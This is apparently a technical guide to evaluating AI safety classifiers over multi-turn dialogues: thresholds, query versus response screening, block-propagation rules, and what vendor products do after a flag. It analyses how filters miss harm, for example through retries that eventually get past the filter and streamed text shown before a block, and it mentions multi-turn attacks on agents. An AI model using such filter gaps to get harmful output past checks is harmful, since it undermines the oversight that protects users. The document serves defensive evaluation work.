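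Hu and colleagues warn that the ranking of the options may not carry over to multi-turn dialogues or to agents. The invented dialogue shows one reason. At a threshold of 0.5, query screening flags only turn 3, where the model refused anyway, while response screening flags turn 4. If only the flagged turn is blocked, the harmful responses in turns 4 and 5 both reach the user under query screening, but only the one in turn 5 does under response screening. If a flag ends the dialogue, both options prevent all the harm, but query screening stops the dialogue one turn earlier. The better side to screen therefore depends partly on what happens after a flag. With agents, a response filter may also run too late, after the model has sent an email or deleted a file.

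### Reading a table of thresholds

Hu and colleagues also report results at Low, Medium and High. Each level changes both the filter's threshold and the definition of harm, so the results don't isolate the effect of the threshold. At Low, the filter blocks anything it rates Low or above, and any response that people rated Low or above counts as harmful. At High, the filter and the definition cover only the most severe texts. Without a filter, the same responses include 141 harmful ones at Low, 46 at Medium and 7 at High.

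The counts and the last column below follow from the published rates.

| Level | Texts screened | Useful | Blocked | Harmful responses shown | Harmful share of shown responses | Harmful share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 86.48% | 0% | 141 | 11.28% | 11.28% |
| Low | Queries | 29.76% | 66.2% | 46 | 10.87% | 3.68% |
| Low | Responses | 53.12% | 41.0% | 46 | 6.23% | 3.68% |
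| Low | Both | 27.44% | 70.0% | 27 | 7.20% | 2.16% |
| Medium | None | 94.00% | 0% | 46 | 3.68% | 3.68% |
| Medium | Queries | 47.84% | 49.8% | 16 | 2.55% | 1.28% |
| Medium | Responses | 85.68% | 9.6% | 30 | 2.65% | 2.40% |
| Medium | Both | 45.84% | 52.1% | 12 | 2.00% | 0.96% |
| High | None | 97.12% | 0% | 7 | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| High | Queries | 72.16% | 25.3% | 5 | 0.54% | 0.40% |
| High | Responses | 95.36% | 1.8% | 7 | 0.57% | 0.56% |
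| High | Both | 71.60% | 25.8% | 5 | 0.54% | 0.40% |

Response screening is the most useful filter at every level, as Hu and colleagues point out. But the table doesn't show what would happen if the filter became stricter while the policy stayed the same. In the "Responses" rows, delivered harm falls from 3.68% to 2.40% and then to 0.56% as the threshold rises, because fewer responses count as harmful. With fixed labels, a higher threshold could only leave delivered harm unchanged or increase it.

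The published figures give only bounds for a response filter that blocks from Low upwards when only Medium and High responses count as harmful. Usefulness would be at least 53.12%, because every response that was useful under the stricter definition of harm is still useful. That is more than the 47.84% for query screening at Medium. Delivered harm would be at most 2.40%, but the figures don't show whether it would be below query screening's 1.28%. If it were, the ceiling rule would no longer select query screening.

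The Low rows also show how much the denominator matters. Among the responses shown, the harmful share is 7.20% with both sides screened and 6.23% with responses only, so the additional filter seems to make the product worse. Per attempt, the result is reversed. Write $h$ for the harmful share of shown responses and $b$ for the share of turns blocked. Then

$$\text{delivered harm} = h\,(1-b),$$

which gives $0.0720 \times 0.300$, or about 2.2%, for both sides and $0.0623 \times 0.590$, or about 3.7%, for responses only. The query filter removed 19 more harmful responses, but it also removed 344 harmless ones. The harmful responses that remained were fewer in number and made up a larger share of a much smaller total.

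At the Low threshold, screening only queries and screening only responses each let through 46 harmful responses. These made up 10.87% of the responses shown with query screening and 6.23% with response screening, because query screening left fewer responses to show. At the High threshold, the response filter blocked 22 responses but missed all seven that people had rated High. The harmful share of shown responses therefore rose from 0.56% to 0.57%, even though the number of harmful responses stayed the same.

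Harmful responses can be reported as a share of responses shown or as a share of turns attempted, and both measures are valid. The share of responses shown is useful to users because it measures how likely a response they see is to be harmful. The share of attempts is useful to operators because it measures how much harm the product delivers for a given amount of use. It is also the better basis for comparing filters that block different amounts, because a filter can't improve it by blocking harmless turns. Readers can calculate both shares if an evaluation publishes the number of turns attempted, blocked and harmful.

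### What a default setting can hide

Many evaluations run each classifier once, at its default threshold. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) studied how users can lead AI agents through illegal tasks over several turns, using tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that also contains benign tasks. Llama Guard was an obvious defence to test because it can read a whole conversation, but it rejected 47.2% of the benign prompts in a preliminary check, so the researchers judged it too conservative and left it out of their main analysis.

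That was reasonable for anyone who planned to use Llama Guard exactly as configured. But the result covers only one threshold, and Talokar and colleagues don't report its value or which version of Llama Guard they ran. At a higher threshold, the classifier might have rejected 2% of benign prompts and still stopped many attacks, or it might have become useless. With stored probabilities, they could have checked this without rerunning the agent.

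They tested OpenAI's moderation service on the attacker's messages and the agent's responses. The service hardly affected the benign tasks and lowered the score for completing harmful ones by about 10% on average. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical questions, where the same service caught only 46% of the harmful ones but blocked almost none of the benign ones. Its default setting seems to favour few false positives, while Llama Guard's favours high recall, so comparing the two at their defaults partly measures this difference in settings.

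Two classifiers with similar recall can also differ greatly in how often they block benign questions. Li and colleagues report in their appendix that Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful medical questions. But of 1,000 benign questions from a medical exam, Llama Guard blocked 6.4% and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

The size of this difference is uncertain because the study's figures are inconsistent. The table in the main text gives false positive rates of 7.4% and 5.3%. It also reports that ShieldGemma blocked 1,044 of 1,100 harmful questions, which is 94.9%, but the percentage printed beside that count is 98.5%. ShieldGemma has fewer false positives in both versions, but by the main table's counts it also blocks fewer harmful questions. In that case, it might simply have a higher threshold on a similar curve.

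A classifier has no single false positive rate, even at its default settings. Llama Guard rejected 6% or 7% of the exam questions but nearly half of the benign agent prompts. The two studies may have used different versions, but the kind of benign text probably matters a lot too.

### Continuous scores and strictness settings

A classifier is easier to adjust if its scores spread out between clearly harmless and clearly harmful, but many classifiers' scores don't. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines a classifier that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the classifier produces a score, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which leaves almost nothing in between for a threshold to separate. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version trained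 to give only the label had smoother scores that tracked its accuracy much better.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to return a risk score from 0 to 100. A larger language model first scored the training texts using a written guide. The team then rescaled those scores so that texts labelled safe in the original datasets fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. Operators can use a cut-off of 20 for a strict policy, 40 (the default) for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. They can also try every cut-off on a small labelled sample and keep the one with the highest F1 score.

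To test whether one classifier can serve several policies, Ding and colleagues collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses with five levels of severity. Under the strict policy, everything above the lowest level counts as harmful, while under the loose policy only the top two levels do. The labels therefore change with the cut-off, as in the Microsoft table, but here the change is intended.

The F1 scores below are for prompts. The last row is what a filter would get for flagging everything.

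| Classifier | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned cut-offs | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned cut-offs | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

FlexGuard is the most robust to policy changes. Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 16 points, or 19%, from the strict policy to the loose one. Part of this drop occurs because half of the prompts are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. This can't explain the whole drop, since the tuned FlexGuard loses less than 6 points on the same labels.

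Llama Guard's strict score is the same as that of a filter that flags every prompt, so tuning for F1 may have lowered its threshold far enough to flag everything. The same seems to have happened to WildGuard on responses under the moderate policy, where it scored 77.5 with its built-in verdict but 54.5 after tuning, which again matches flagging everything. F1 gives no special protection to harmless users, so an evaluator who tunes for it needs a separate limit on false positives.

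Qwen3Guard's settings are coarser. Strict mode counts its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Its developers trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and labelled a text controversial when the models disagreed. Switching modes therefore moves the cut-off from one side of these borderline texts to the other.

The better mode depends on the benchmark. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest model scores 68.9 on ToxicChat prompts in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled Aegis evidently had a broader definition of unsafe than those who labelled ToxicChat.

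Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better of its strict and loose modes on each of seven benchmarks, according to a note under the table. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose, below the 87.0 that the same table gives for PolyGuard, a competitor with no choice of mode. Qwen3Guard's lead therefore depends on knowing in advance which mode suits each benchmark. Developers of a product with one stable policy could learn which mode suits it from their own labelled data, but an evaluator who picks the mode after seeing the test results overstates how well the filter will do.

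*Gate AI* (2026) avoids this by using one operating point for every dataset. It also recalculates the threshold that each dataset would need for the same false positive rate and reports how widely those thresholds vary. If they vary a lot, the shared operating point is wrong for some of the data.

### A procedure for fixing the threshold

1. **Separate the dialogues.** Set aside harmless and harmful dialogues for choosing the threshold, and report results on others. All turns of a dialogue belong in the same group, as do variants of the same attack script. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) follows this separation with single prompts. In one version, it sets the threshold on 200 prompts from a curated dataset and tests it on the rest. In another, it uses separate groups of real users' prompts for the two steps, which is closer to what a product will face.

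2. **Choose a limit on false positives and state its unit.** One per cent of harmless texts is a different limit from 1% of harmless dialogues, because each additional turn gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. *Beyond AUROC* reports results for limits of 1% and 5%.

3. **Find the threshold.** With $n$ harmless scores and a limit of $\alpha$, take the lowest threshold at which no more than $\alpha n$ of them reach it. For 200 harmless texts and a limit of 1%, that allows two flags. This is a weak basis for a decision, since a filter that flags 2 of 200 could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6% (a 95% interval). With 20 flags in 2,000 texts, the range is about 0.6% to 1.5%.

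4. **Compare the sides.** Queries and responses can have different thresholds, so that a turn has a flag if $q_t \ge \tau_q$ or $r_t \ge \tau_r$. Trying 20 values for each gives 400 combinations, all from the stored scores. Discard those that exceed the limit on false positives or the ceiling on delivered harm, and keep the one that leaves the most useful responses.

5. **Freeze the setting and run the test.** Publish the false positive rate that actually occurred next to the intended one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the first by the second, so 1 means on target. A threshold that met a 1% limit on one set of dialogues may miss it on another.

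6. **Report the whole curve.** For each threshold, give recall, the false positive rate, the share of turns blocked and delivered harm per attempt, and mark the setting chosen in advance. For dialogues, add how many have a flag by each turn. The harm labels must stay the same along the curve, and a second policy needs a second curve. For a classifier that normally returns only a label, token probabilities can supply the scores, as in *TWGuard* (2026). Without them, the evaluator has one point to report and should present it as one.

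## Deciding what a flag does to the rest of the dialogue

After fixing the threshold, the evaluator still needs a block-propagation rule, because the user and the chat model in a stored dialogue continued as if nothing had been flagged. Depending on the rule, the same flags can make a classifier look weak or nearly perfect.

### The three rules

In a dialogue of $T$ turns, let $f_t$ equal 1 if turn $t$ is flagged and 0 otherwise. Let $t^*$ be the first flagged turn, with $t^* = \infty$ if no turn is flagged.

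| Rule | Turn $t$ counts as blocked if | Assumption about the product | Assumption about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-only | $f_t = 1$ | It hides the flagged turn and lets the dialogue go on | The user's next message is the same as it would have been without the block |
| Later-turns | $t \ge t^*$ | It ends the dialogue at the first flag | The user gives up and doesn't try again in a new chat |
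| Whole-dialogue | $t^* \le T$ | It shows nothing until the dialogue is over | The user hasn't read or used the earlier responses |

The turn-only rule also assumes that the chat model's later replies would be the same if the flagged reply had been withheld. For example, if the filter withholds a list of a woman's weekly movements in turn 3 and the user asks for the list as a table in turn 4, the model can comply in the stored dialogue because its history contains the list rather than a refusal.

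Let $h_t$ equal 1 if the response in turn $t$ is harmful, and $b_t$ equal 1 if the turn counts as blocked. The number of harmful responses delivered is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\,(1-b_t).$$

Every turn that the turn-only rule blocks is also blocked under the later-turns rule, and every turn that the later-turns rule blocks is also blocked under the whole-dialogue rule. So $D_{\text{turn}} \ge D_{\text{later}} \ge D_{\text{whole}}$ for any set of flags. In a dialogue with at least one flag, the gaps are

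$$D_{\text{turn}} - D_{\text{later}} = \sum_{t>t^*} h_t\,(1-f_t), \qquad D_{\text{later}} - D_{\text{whole}} = \sum_{t<t^*} h_t .$$

The first gap consists of harmful responses that the classifier missed after its first flag. A product that ends the dialogue at that flag prevents these. The second gap consists of harmful responses that the user received before the first flag, which no live filter could have prevented at that point.

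### One dialogue under each rule

The responses in turns 3, 4 and 5 of this invented dialogue are harmful.

| Turn | Query score | Response score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | harmless |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | harmless |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | harmful |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | harmful |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | harmful |

The last three columns give the number of harmful responses that count as delivered.

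| Threshold | Turns with a flag | Turn-only | Later-turns | Whole-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both scores in turn 4 are just below the 0.5 threshold. The harmful response in that turn gets through under the turn-only rule but not under the later-turns rule, since a product that ends the dialogue at turn 3 never reaches turn 4.

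At 0.7, the first flag comes in turn 5, after the user has read two harmful responses. The whole-dialogue rule counts every harmful response as stopped, including those two, at all three thresholds, so an evaluator who relies on it would see no drawback in raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. In a live product, that change would let two more harmful responses reach the user. The rule also overstates over-blocking, because it counts the harmless responses in turns 1 and 2 as blocked at every threshold.

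The choice of rule matters even more when an outcome judge gives one verdict per dialogue. Suppose a dialogue has four harmful responses, and a classifier flags each of them independently with a probability of 60% and flags nothing else. Under the turn-only rule, the classifier must flag all four to leave the dialogue free of harm, which has a probability of $0.6^4$, or 13%. Under the later-turns rule, it must flag the first, which has a probability of 60%. Under the whole-dialogue rule, it can flag any one of the four, which has a probability of $1-0.4^4$, or 97%. Real errors are seldom independent, but the example shows how much the same classifier's results can vary with the rule.

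If only the last response in a dialogue is harmful, the whole-dialogue and later-turns rules give the same delivered harm, because no harmful response can come before the first flag. Scripted attacks that build up to one dangerous answer come close to this case, so the whole-dialogue rule is easier to defend in the 2024 test by Gibbs and colleagues than it would be for dialogues with harm throughout.

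The whole-dialogue rule also suits tasks in which nobody needs to act before the dialogue ends, such as removing harmful dialogues from training data or choosing accounts for human review. The result is then a detection rate and should be reported as one.

### HRGuard and a comparison with mixed rules

Tan and colleagues used the later-turns rule for their own filter and the turn-only rule for its competitors. They ran an offline gate in order through the 1,000 stored dialogues from each of eight chat models, half with manipulators and half with possible victims.

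For every response, GPT-4o-mini labels signs of manipulation, and each label has a weight. A plan for timed follow-up messages adds 3 points, a request for money dressed up as affection adds 5, and a proper refusal subtracts 4. If the points for turn $t$ add up to $v_t$, the running total is

$$c_t = \max(0,\; 0.85\,c_{t-1} + v_t).$$

The gate triggers when the points for a single turn, $v_t$, reach 5 or the running total, $c_t$, reaches 6. Some serious labels trigger it regardless of the points. Two consecutive 4-point responses would each stay below the single-turn limit, but the running total would reach $0.85 \times 4 + 4 = 7.4$ at the second and trigger the gate.

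When the gate triggers, it replaces the response with a fixed refusal and drops all later turns. In one dialogue, a user wants a lonely person he met through online dating to keep thinking about him. In turn 4 he asks for a sequence of messages to send after each missed reply, and the chat model writes it. The gate replaces that response and removes turn 5, but the model's responses in turns 1 to 3 remain.

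GPT-4o-mini, which also served as the main outcome judge, found harmful help in 78.9% of the manipulators' dialogues before filtering and 10.1% after, averaged over the eight models. For seven models, the share after filtering was 0.6% or less. For the eighth, Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 79.4% to 79.6%.

The gate triggered on 48.5% of all dialogues, first triggering at turn 1.84 on average. Because it skips the victims' dialogues, which are half of the total, it stopped about 97% of the manipulators' dialogues. In each dialogue it stopped, it removed an average of $5 - 1.84 + 1$, or about 4.2, of the five responses. For these dialogues, the outcome judge received a fixed refusal and, on average, less than one response by the chat model.

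Tan and colleagues suggest that the failure on Qwen2.5-14B reflects sensitivity to the source dialogues or to the scoring pipeline, but their figures point to a mix-up in the evaluation. The gate triggered on an average of 48.5% of dialogues across the eight models. Since the rate for each of the other seven was at most 50%, the gate must have triggered on at least 38% of Qwen2.5-14B's dialogues ($8 \times 48.5 - 7 \times 50$). Each of those should contain a fixed refusal, yet the measured refusal rate rose only from 25.7% to 26.2%. Two outcome judges other than GPT-4o-mini found harmful help in only 0.1% and 0.2% of the model's filtered dialogues, so GPT-4o-mini was probably given the unfiltered ones by mistake.

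The comparison with the competitors averages the four chat models on which the team tested every filter, and it includes the victims' dialogues.

| Filter | Dialogues with harmful help | Rule | Uses the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | none | no |
| ShieldGemma | 40.2% | turn-only | no |
| Qwen3Guard | 38.8% | turn-only | no |
| Llama Guard | 26.8% | turn-only | no |
| HRGuard | 2.0% | later-turns | yes |

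HRGuard's lead could come from its rule, labels designed for this kind of manipulation, its memory of earlier turns or the information about the user's role. The table can't separate these causes. A fairer test could use the same stored flags but also end each dialogue at Llama Guard's first flag. That rule would probably help Llama Guard much more than ShieldGemma, which can't have caught much if harm fell by only one point.

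The role information mainly hides over-blocking. It prevents the gate from blocking victims, so the false positive rate on victims is zero by construction. When Tan and colleagues removed it for two chat models, the gate wrongly blocked 7.6% and 5.2% of the victims' dialogues and missed no more manipulators than before. These figures are more realistic because someone running a live product doesn't have role information. Skipping the victims can also leave harm in place. After filtering, GPT-4o-mini still classified 8.5% of the dialogues with Gemma-4-26B as containing harmful help, and nearly all of these were victims' dialogues that the gate hadn't checked.

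#### Why the threshold grid is flat

On two chat models, the team tried turn limits of 4 to 6, running-total limits of 5 to 7 and three rates of decay. With the role information, the trigger rate stayed at 49.5% for one model and 46.3% for the other, and harm in the manipulators' dialogues stayed at 0.0%. These stable results are weak evidence of robustness, because a typical manipulative turn scored 13 to 15 points, far above every limit they tried. The serious labels alone triggered the gate on 45.5% and 43.7% of dialogues, so removing both limits would have made little difference.

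The main experiment judged the shortened dialogues, but for the grid the researchers counted every dialogue in which the gate triggered as a refusal. Under this whole-dialogue rule, a harmful response in turn 1 is not counted if the gate triggers in turn 2. A higher limit that delayed the trigger would therefore not increase the measured harm. Extending the grid to limits of 20 points would test the settings better, but only if a judge also read what the user received before the trigger.

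#### Four outcome judges

The team repeated the judging with three other models. It excluded the dialogues each judge had generated, so each judge's average covers seven chat models instead of eight.

| Outcome judge | Harmful, unfiltered | Harmful, filtered | Refusals, unfiltered | Refusals, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4% | 7.1% | 31.9% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 34.8% | 1.3% | 11.2% | 57.5% |
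| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.9% | 33.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 81.4% |

With Llama-3.2-3B as the judge, the gate appears to increase harm by 20 points, although the judge also detects many more refusals. Tan and colleagues think it often misclassifies refusals as harmful help. The fixed refusal mentions manipulation, deception, secrecy and coercion, and those words may be enough to cause the error in such a small model. The judge also marked 98.5% of Gemma's unfiltered dialogues as harmful, even though half of them came from victims asking for protection. The 20-point increase is therefore weak evidence against the gate, but it shows that a poor judge can reverse the result of a filtering study.

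A separate check with Qwen2.5-7B offers better support for the gate, because Qwen only scored finished dialogues, while GPT-4o-mini also made the trigger decisions in the main experiment. DeepSeek's figures appear to contain a copying error, since two of its results for Gemma match GPT-4o-mini's to the last digit. With Gemma excluded, the share of dialogues DeepSeek rated harmful still falls from 31.6% to 0.1%, so the conclusion stands.

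Two people also labelled 160 items. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on refusals in 92% to 93% of cases, but there were few items that both the people and the model labelled harmful. The check therefore supports the refusal figures more than the harm figures. The people judged only the final output of each dialogue, which in a shortened dialogue is the fixed refusal. A check of this kind therefore misses any harmful response before the trigger, as the whole-dialogue rule does.

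### RealHarm and unequal treatment of safe dialogues

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked how many real chatbot failures existing filters would have prevented. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 with enough of the conversation on record. For each, they wrote a safe version that changed only the chatbot's messages, which gave them a test set of 68 unsafe and 68 safe dialogues.

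Most of the filters could not process a full conversation, so the team ran them on one message at a time. An unsafe dialogue counted as detected if the filter flagged any message, from the user or the chatbot. In safe dialogues, the team counted only flags on the chatbot's messages, because a safe dialogue can still contain a problematic user message that the filter may be right to flag.

This makes both error rates look better than they would for a product that screens both sides. Flags on user messages can raise recall, but they can't raise the false positive rate. Suppose a filter flags the user's message in 30 of the 68 pairs and never flags the chatbot. Under this protocol, it has a recall of 44% and no false positives, even though it can't tell a bad dialogue from its corrected version. The same 30 messages appear in the safe dialogues, so a product that screened both sides would block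 44% of those too. A product that screened only the chatbot would block nothing in either set.

Le Jeune and colleagues consider the rule for safe dialogues closer to real deployment. That is true of products that screen only responses, but recall should then also be calculated from responses alone. The published counts don't show how many detections depended on user messages. Reporting two pairs of rates, one with both sides screened and one with only the chatbot's responses screened, would solve the problem.

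The paper's column of false positive rates has a separate error. It divides false positives by all flags instead of by the number of safe dialogues. LLM Guard, for example, has 35 false positives among 87 flags, which the paper reports as a rate of 40.2%. The correct rate is 51.5%, or 35 of the 68 safe dialogues. The rates below use the correct denominator.

| Filter | Unsafe dialogues flagged | Recall | Safe dialogues flagged | False positive rate |
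|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 89.7% | 5 | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 88.2% | 3 | 4.4% |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76.5% | 35 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 75.0% | 2 | 2.9% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 69.1% | 8 | 11.8% |
| Lakera | 38 | 55.9% | 33 | 48.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50.0% | 17 | 25.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 48.5% | 1 | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 42.6% | 12 | 17.6% |
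| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 42.6% | 19 | 27.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35.3% | 12 | 17.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 11.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective API | 7 | 10.3% | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did best, but they had two advantages. In the prompt, the team listed the hazard categories it had derived from these same incidents and told the models to consider the whole conversation at once. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which toxic-text detectors aren't designed to find. The sample is also small. Llama Guard's recall, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 54%.

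Even the recall column doesn't measure prevention, because a flag anywhere in a dialogue makes the whole dialogue count as detected. In one incident, a user asked Meta's BlenderBot who a terrorist was, and it named a Dutch politician. The user then asked who she was, and it gave a short, harmless account of her career. A filter that flagged only this last reply would be counted as detecting the incident, even though the accusation had already appeared. Comparing the turn of the first flag with the turn of the first harmful response would show how many of the 61 incidents GPT-4o could have stopped.

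### What products do after a flag

To choose a rule for a product, the evaluator needs to know what the product does with flagged text and whether the user can continue the conversation. Cloud services often leave much of this to the developer. Azure OpenAI returns an error for a filtered prompt and marks a filtered response, and Microsoft describes the next step as specific to the application. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon Bedrock replaces a blocked response with a preset message. If the guardrail blocks the user's input, Bedrock discards the model's work on it and returns the preset message.

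#### Flagged text that stays in the history

A chat application normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one, and in Bedrock's conversation interface the guardrail checks all of them by default. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that developers can limit the check to the latest message by marking it. In its example, a guardrail forbids the topic of heavy metal. If a user asks for a heavy metal playlist and then for a jazz playlist, the guardrail would probably block the jazz request too if the application keeps the blocked request and sends the full history without marking anything. The sample refusal also mentions heavy metal, so it could cause another flag if the application saved it.

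If flagged text stays in the chat history, a single flagged request can cause the filter to block every later turn. An application can avoid this by keeping flagged text out of its records. AWS's chatbot, QnABot, blocks harmful content before it reaches the stored chat history, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Integration*.

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API face the same issue. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, once the classifier triggers a refusal, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the flagged turn or clears the whole history.

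In BastionGPT, a chat product used for clinical and forensic records, a block can apply to a single message and still affect the rest of the chat. One of the company's help pages says that a block affects only the blocked message and that the user's account stays open. But BastionGPT's *Why is my sensitive content blocked?* advises users to start a new chat after a block, because the old one often remains sensitive to the blocked content.

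#### Editing, switching and closing

When a filter flags a Claude Fable 5 request in Anthropic's chat apps, a less capable Opus model answers it and normally stays for the rest of the chat. The user can switch back, but the original request may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* recommends editing the earlier message first. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the chat until they edit the message or send it to another model.

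Opus 5 works similarly, except when a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning. The filter then blocks the request, and no other model takes over, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

In the API, a refused request goes to another model only if the developer sets this up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how, once the other model has answered, later requests in that conversation go straight to it for about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so the original model may still receive a later turn.

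Closing a chat completely seems to be rarer. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end a chat after a user repeatedly asked for harmful content. The chat model itself triggered the ending, without a guardrail classifier. The user could send no more messages in that chat but could edit an earlier one or start a new chat.

| Behaviour after a flag | Example | Closest rule |
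|---|---|---|
| A preset message replaces the flagged text, and later checks ignore that text | Bedrock with only the latest message marked | Turn-only |
| The flagged text stays in the history, and the filter reads it again | Bedrock by default; Claude's programming interface without a reset | Later-turns, for as long as the text stays |
| The chat pauses until the user edits the message | Claude apps with switching off | Turn-only, but with a new message that the stored dialogue lacks |
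| Another model takes over | Claude apps by default | Later-turns for the first model's harm; no rule covers the second model's answers |
| The chat closes | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Later-turns, until the user edits a message or opens a new chat |

None of these products takes back earlier answers, so none matches the whole-dialogue rule. The switch to another model is the hardest case for post-hoc filtering. If Fable 5 would have given a harmful response in turn 4 and Opus answers instead, the later-turns rule correctly removes Fable's response, but Opus's answer may also be harmful. To measure what the user receives, the evaluator has to generate the Opus answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the evaluation software Inspect records which model answered each request, which can help in live runs.

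#### Text that appears before the block

Users sometimes see part of a blocked response, but all three rules treat it as completely hidden. Many products show a response word by word while the model is still writing. Bedrock can run its guardrail in the background as the text appears, and Claude's classifiers can stop a response partway through. Anthropic advises developers to discard the unfinished text, but a user may already have read it. If the dangerous detail comes in the first paragraph and the flag in the third, the evaluator should count the first paragraph as delivered. To check this with stored responses, the evaluator must score them in pieces, at the points where the live filter would have run.

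Bedrock can also mask personal details instead of blocking the response. It reports masking and blocking with the same code, so an evaluator who counts only the codes would record a useful answer as blocked when only one name had been removed. AWS explains that the detailed log distinguishes the two.

### Rules for agents and vendor filters

Some systems fall between the turn-only and later-turns rules because they let an AI agent try again after a block. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the guardrail blocks the action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. The episode ends only after the agent has used up a fixed number of attempts. A stored dialogue contains just one of these attempts, so it can't show whether the next would have been safe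 or still unsafe but better disguised.

Retries can also weaken a filter. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, lists up to five retries as one way to handle a blocked reply. Suppose the model writes a harmful reply on every attempt and the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. Over the first attempt and five retries, the chance that a harmful reply gets through is $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. An evaluator who scored only the first reply would report 10%. According to the study, a blocked reply's remaining tool calls must not run, but a call that started early may already have finished.

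The later-turns rule is simpler to apply but can leave little to evaluate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) applied a similar rule to 55,207 stored ChatGPT conversations. It filtered user messages by topic rather than safety and stopped judging a conversation at the first rejected message. Only 9.6% of second messages passed, so few conversations had a judged third turn. The unjudged turns can't be assumed harmless. An evaluator who applies the later-turns rule to a guardrail should still have the outcome judge label the turns after the flag, to measure how much harm the block prevented.

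Filters outside a benchmark's control can also affect agent evaluations, because some companies run their own in front of the chat model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on cybersecurity tasks, stops a run at the first refusal or filter event and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. This is a later-turns rule that gives credit for earlier work. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a filter ended at least one of Claude Fable 5.2's turns in 42 of 340 laboratory episodes. The benchmark counts blocked answers as refusals, so its safety results reflect the model and the filter together.

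*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reports its results with runs stopped by a vendor's filter counted as stops, and again with those runs removed. No model's safety rank changed, but this was an easy test because the filters stopped only ten runs, nine of them at the agent's first call. With post-hoc filtering, the evaluator can make a similar comparison by applying the turn-only and later-turns rules to the same flags. If the ranking of the classifiers changes, the evaluator has to justify the choice of rule by how the product actually behaves.

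## How classifier errors add up over many turns

A classifier that rarely makes a mistake on a single turn can still interrupt many conversations, because every turn is another chance to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags a harmless turn with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent of each other. It leaves all $T$ turns of a harmless dialogue alone with probability $(1-f)^T$, so the chance of at least one false flag is

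$$F = 1-(1-f)^T .$$

At a false positive rate of 2% per turn, 18.3% of harmless ten-turn dialogues get a flag.

### The cost to harmless users

How many harmless turns these flags remove depends on the block-propagation rule. If only the flagged turn counts as blocked, users lose 2% of their turns. If one flag blocks the whole dialogue, they lose 18.3%. Under the later-turns rule, turn $t$ is lost if the classifier has flagged that turn or any earlier one, which has probability $1-(1-f)^t$. The average over all turns is

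$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-f)^t\big] = 1-\frac{(1-f)\,\big[1-(1-f)^T\big]}{fT},$$

or about 10.4% for ten turns.

| Turns | Harmless turns lost, turn-only | Harmless turns lost, later-turns | Harmless turns lost, whole-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 18.6% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 2% | 37.7% | 63.6% |

The last column is also the share of dialogues with at least one false flag, whichever rule applies.

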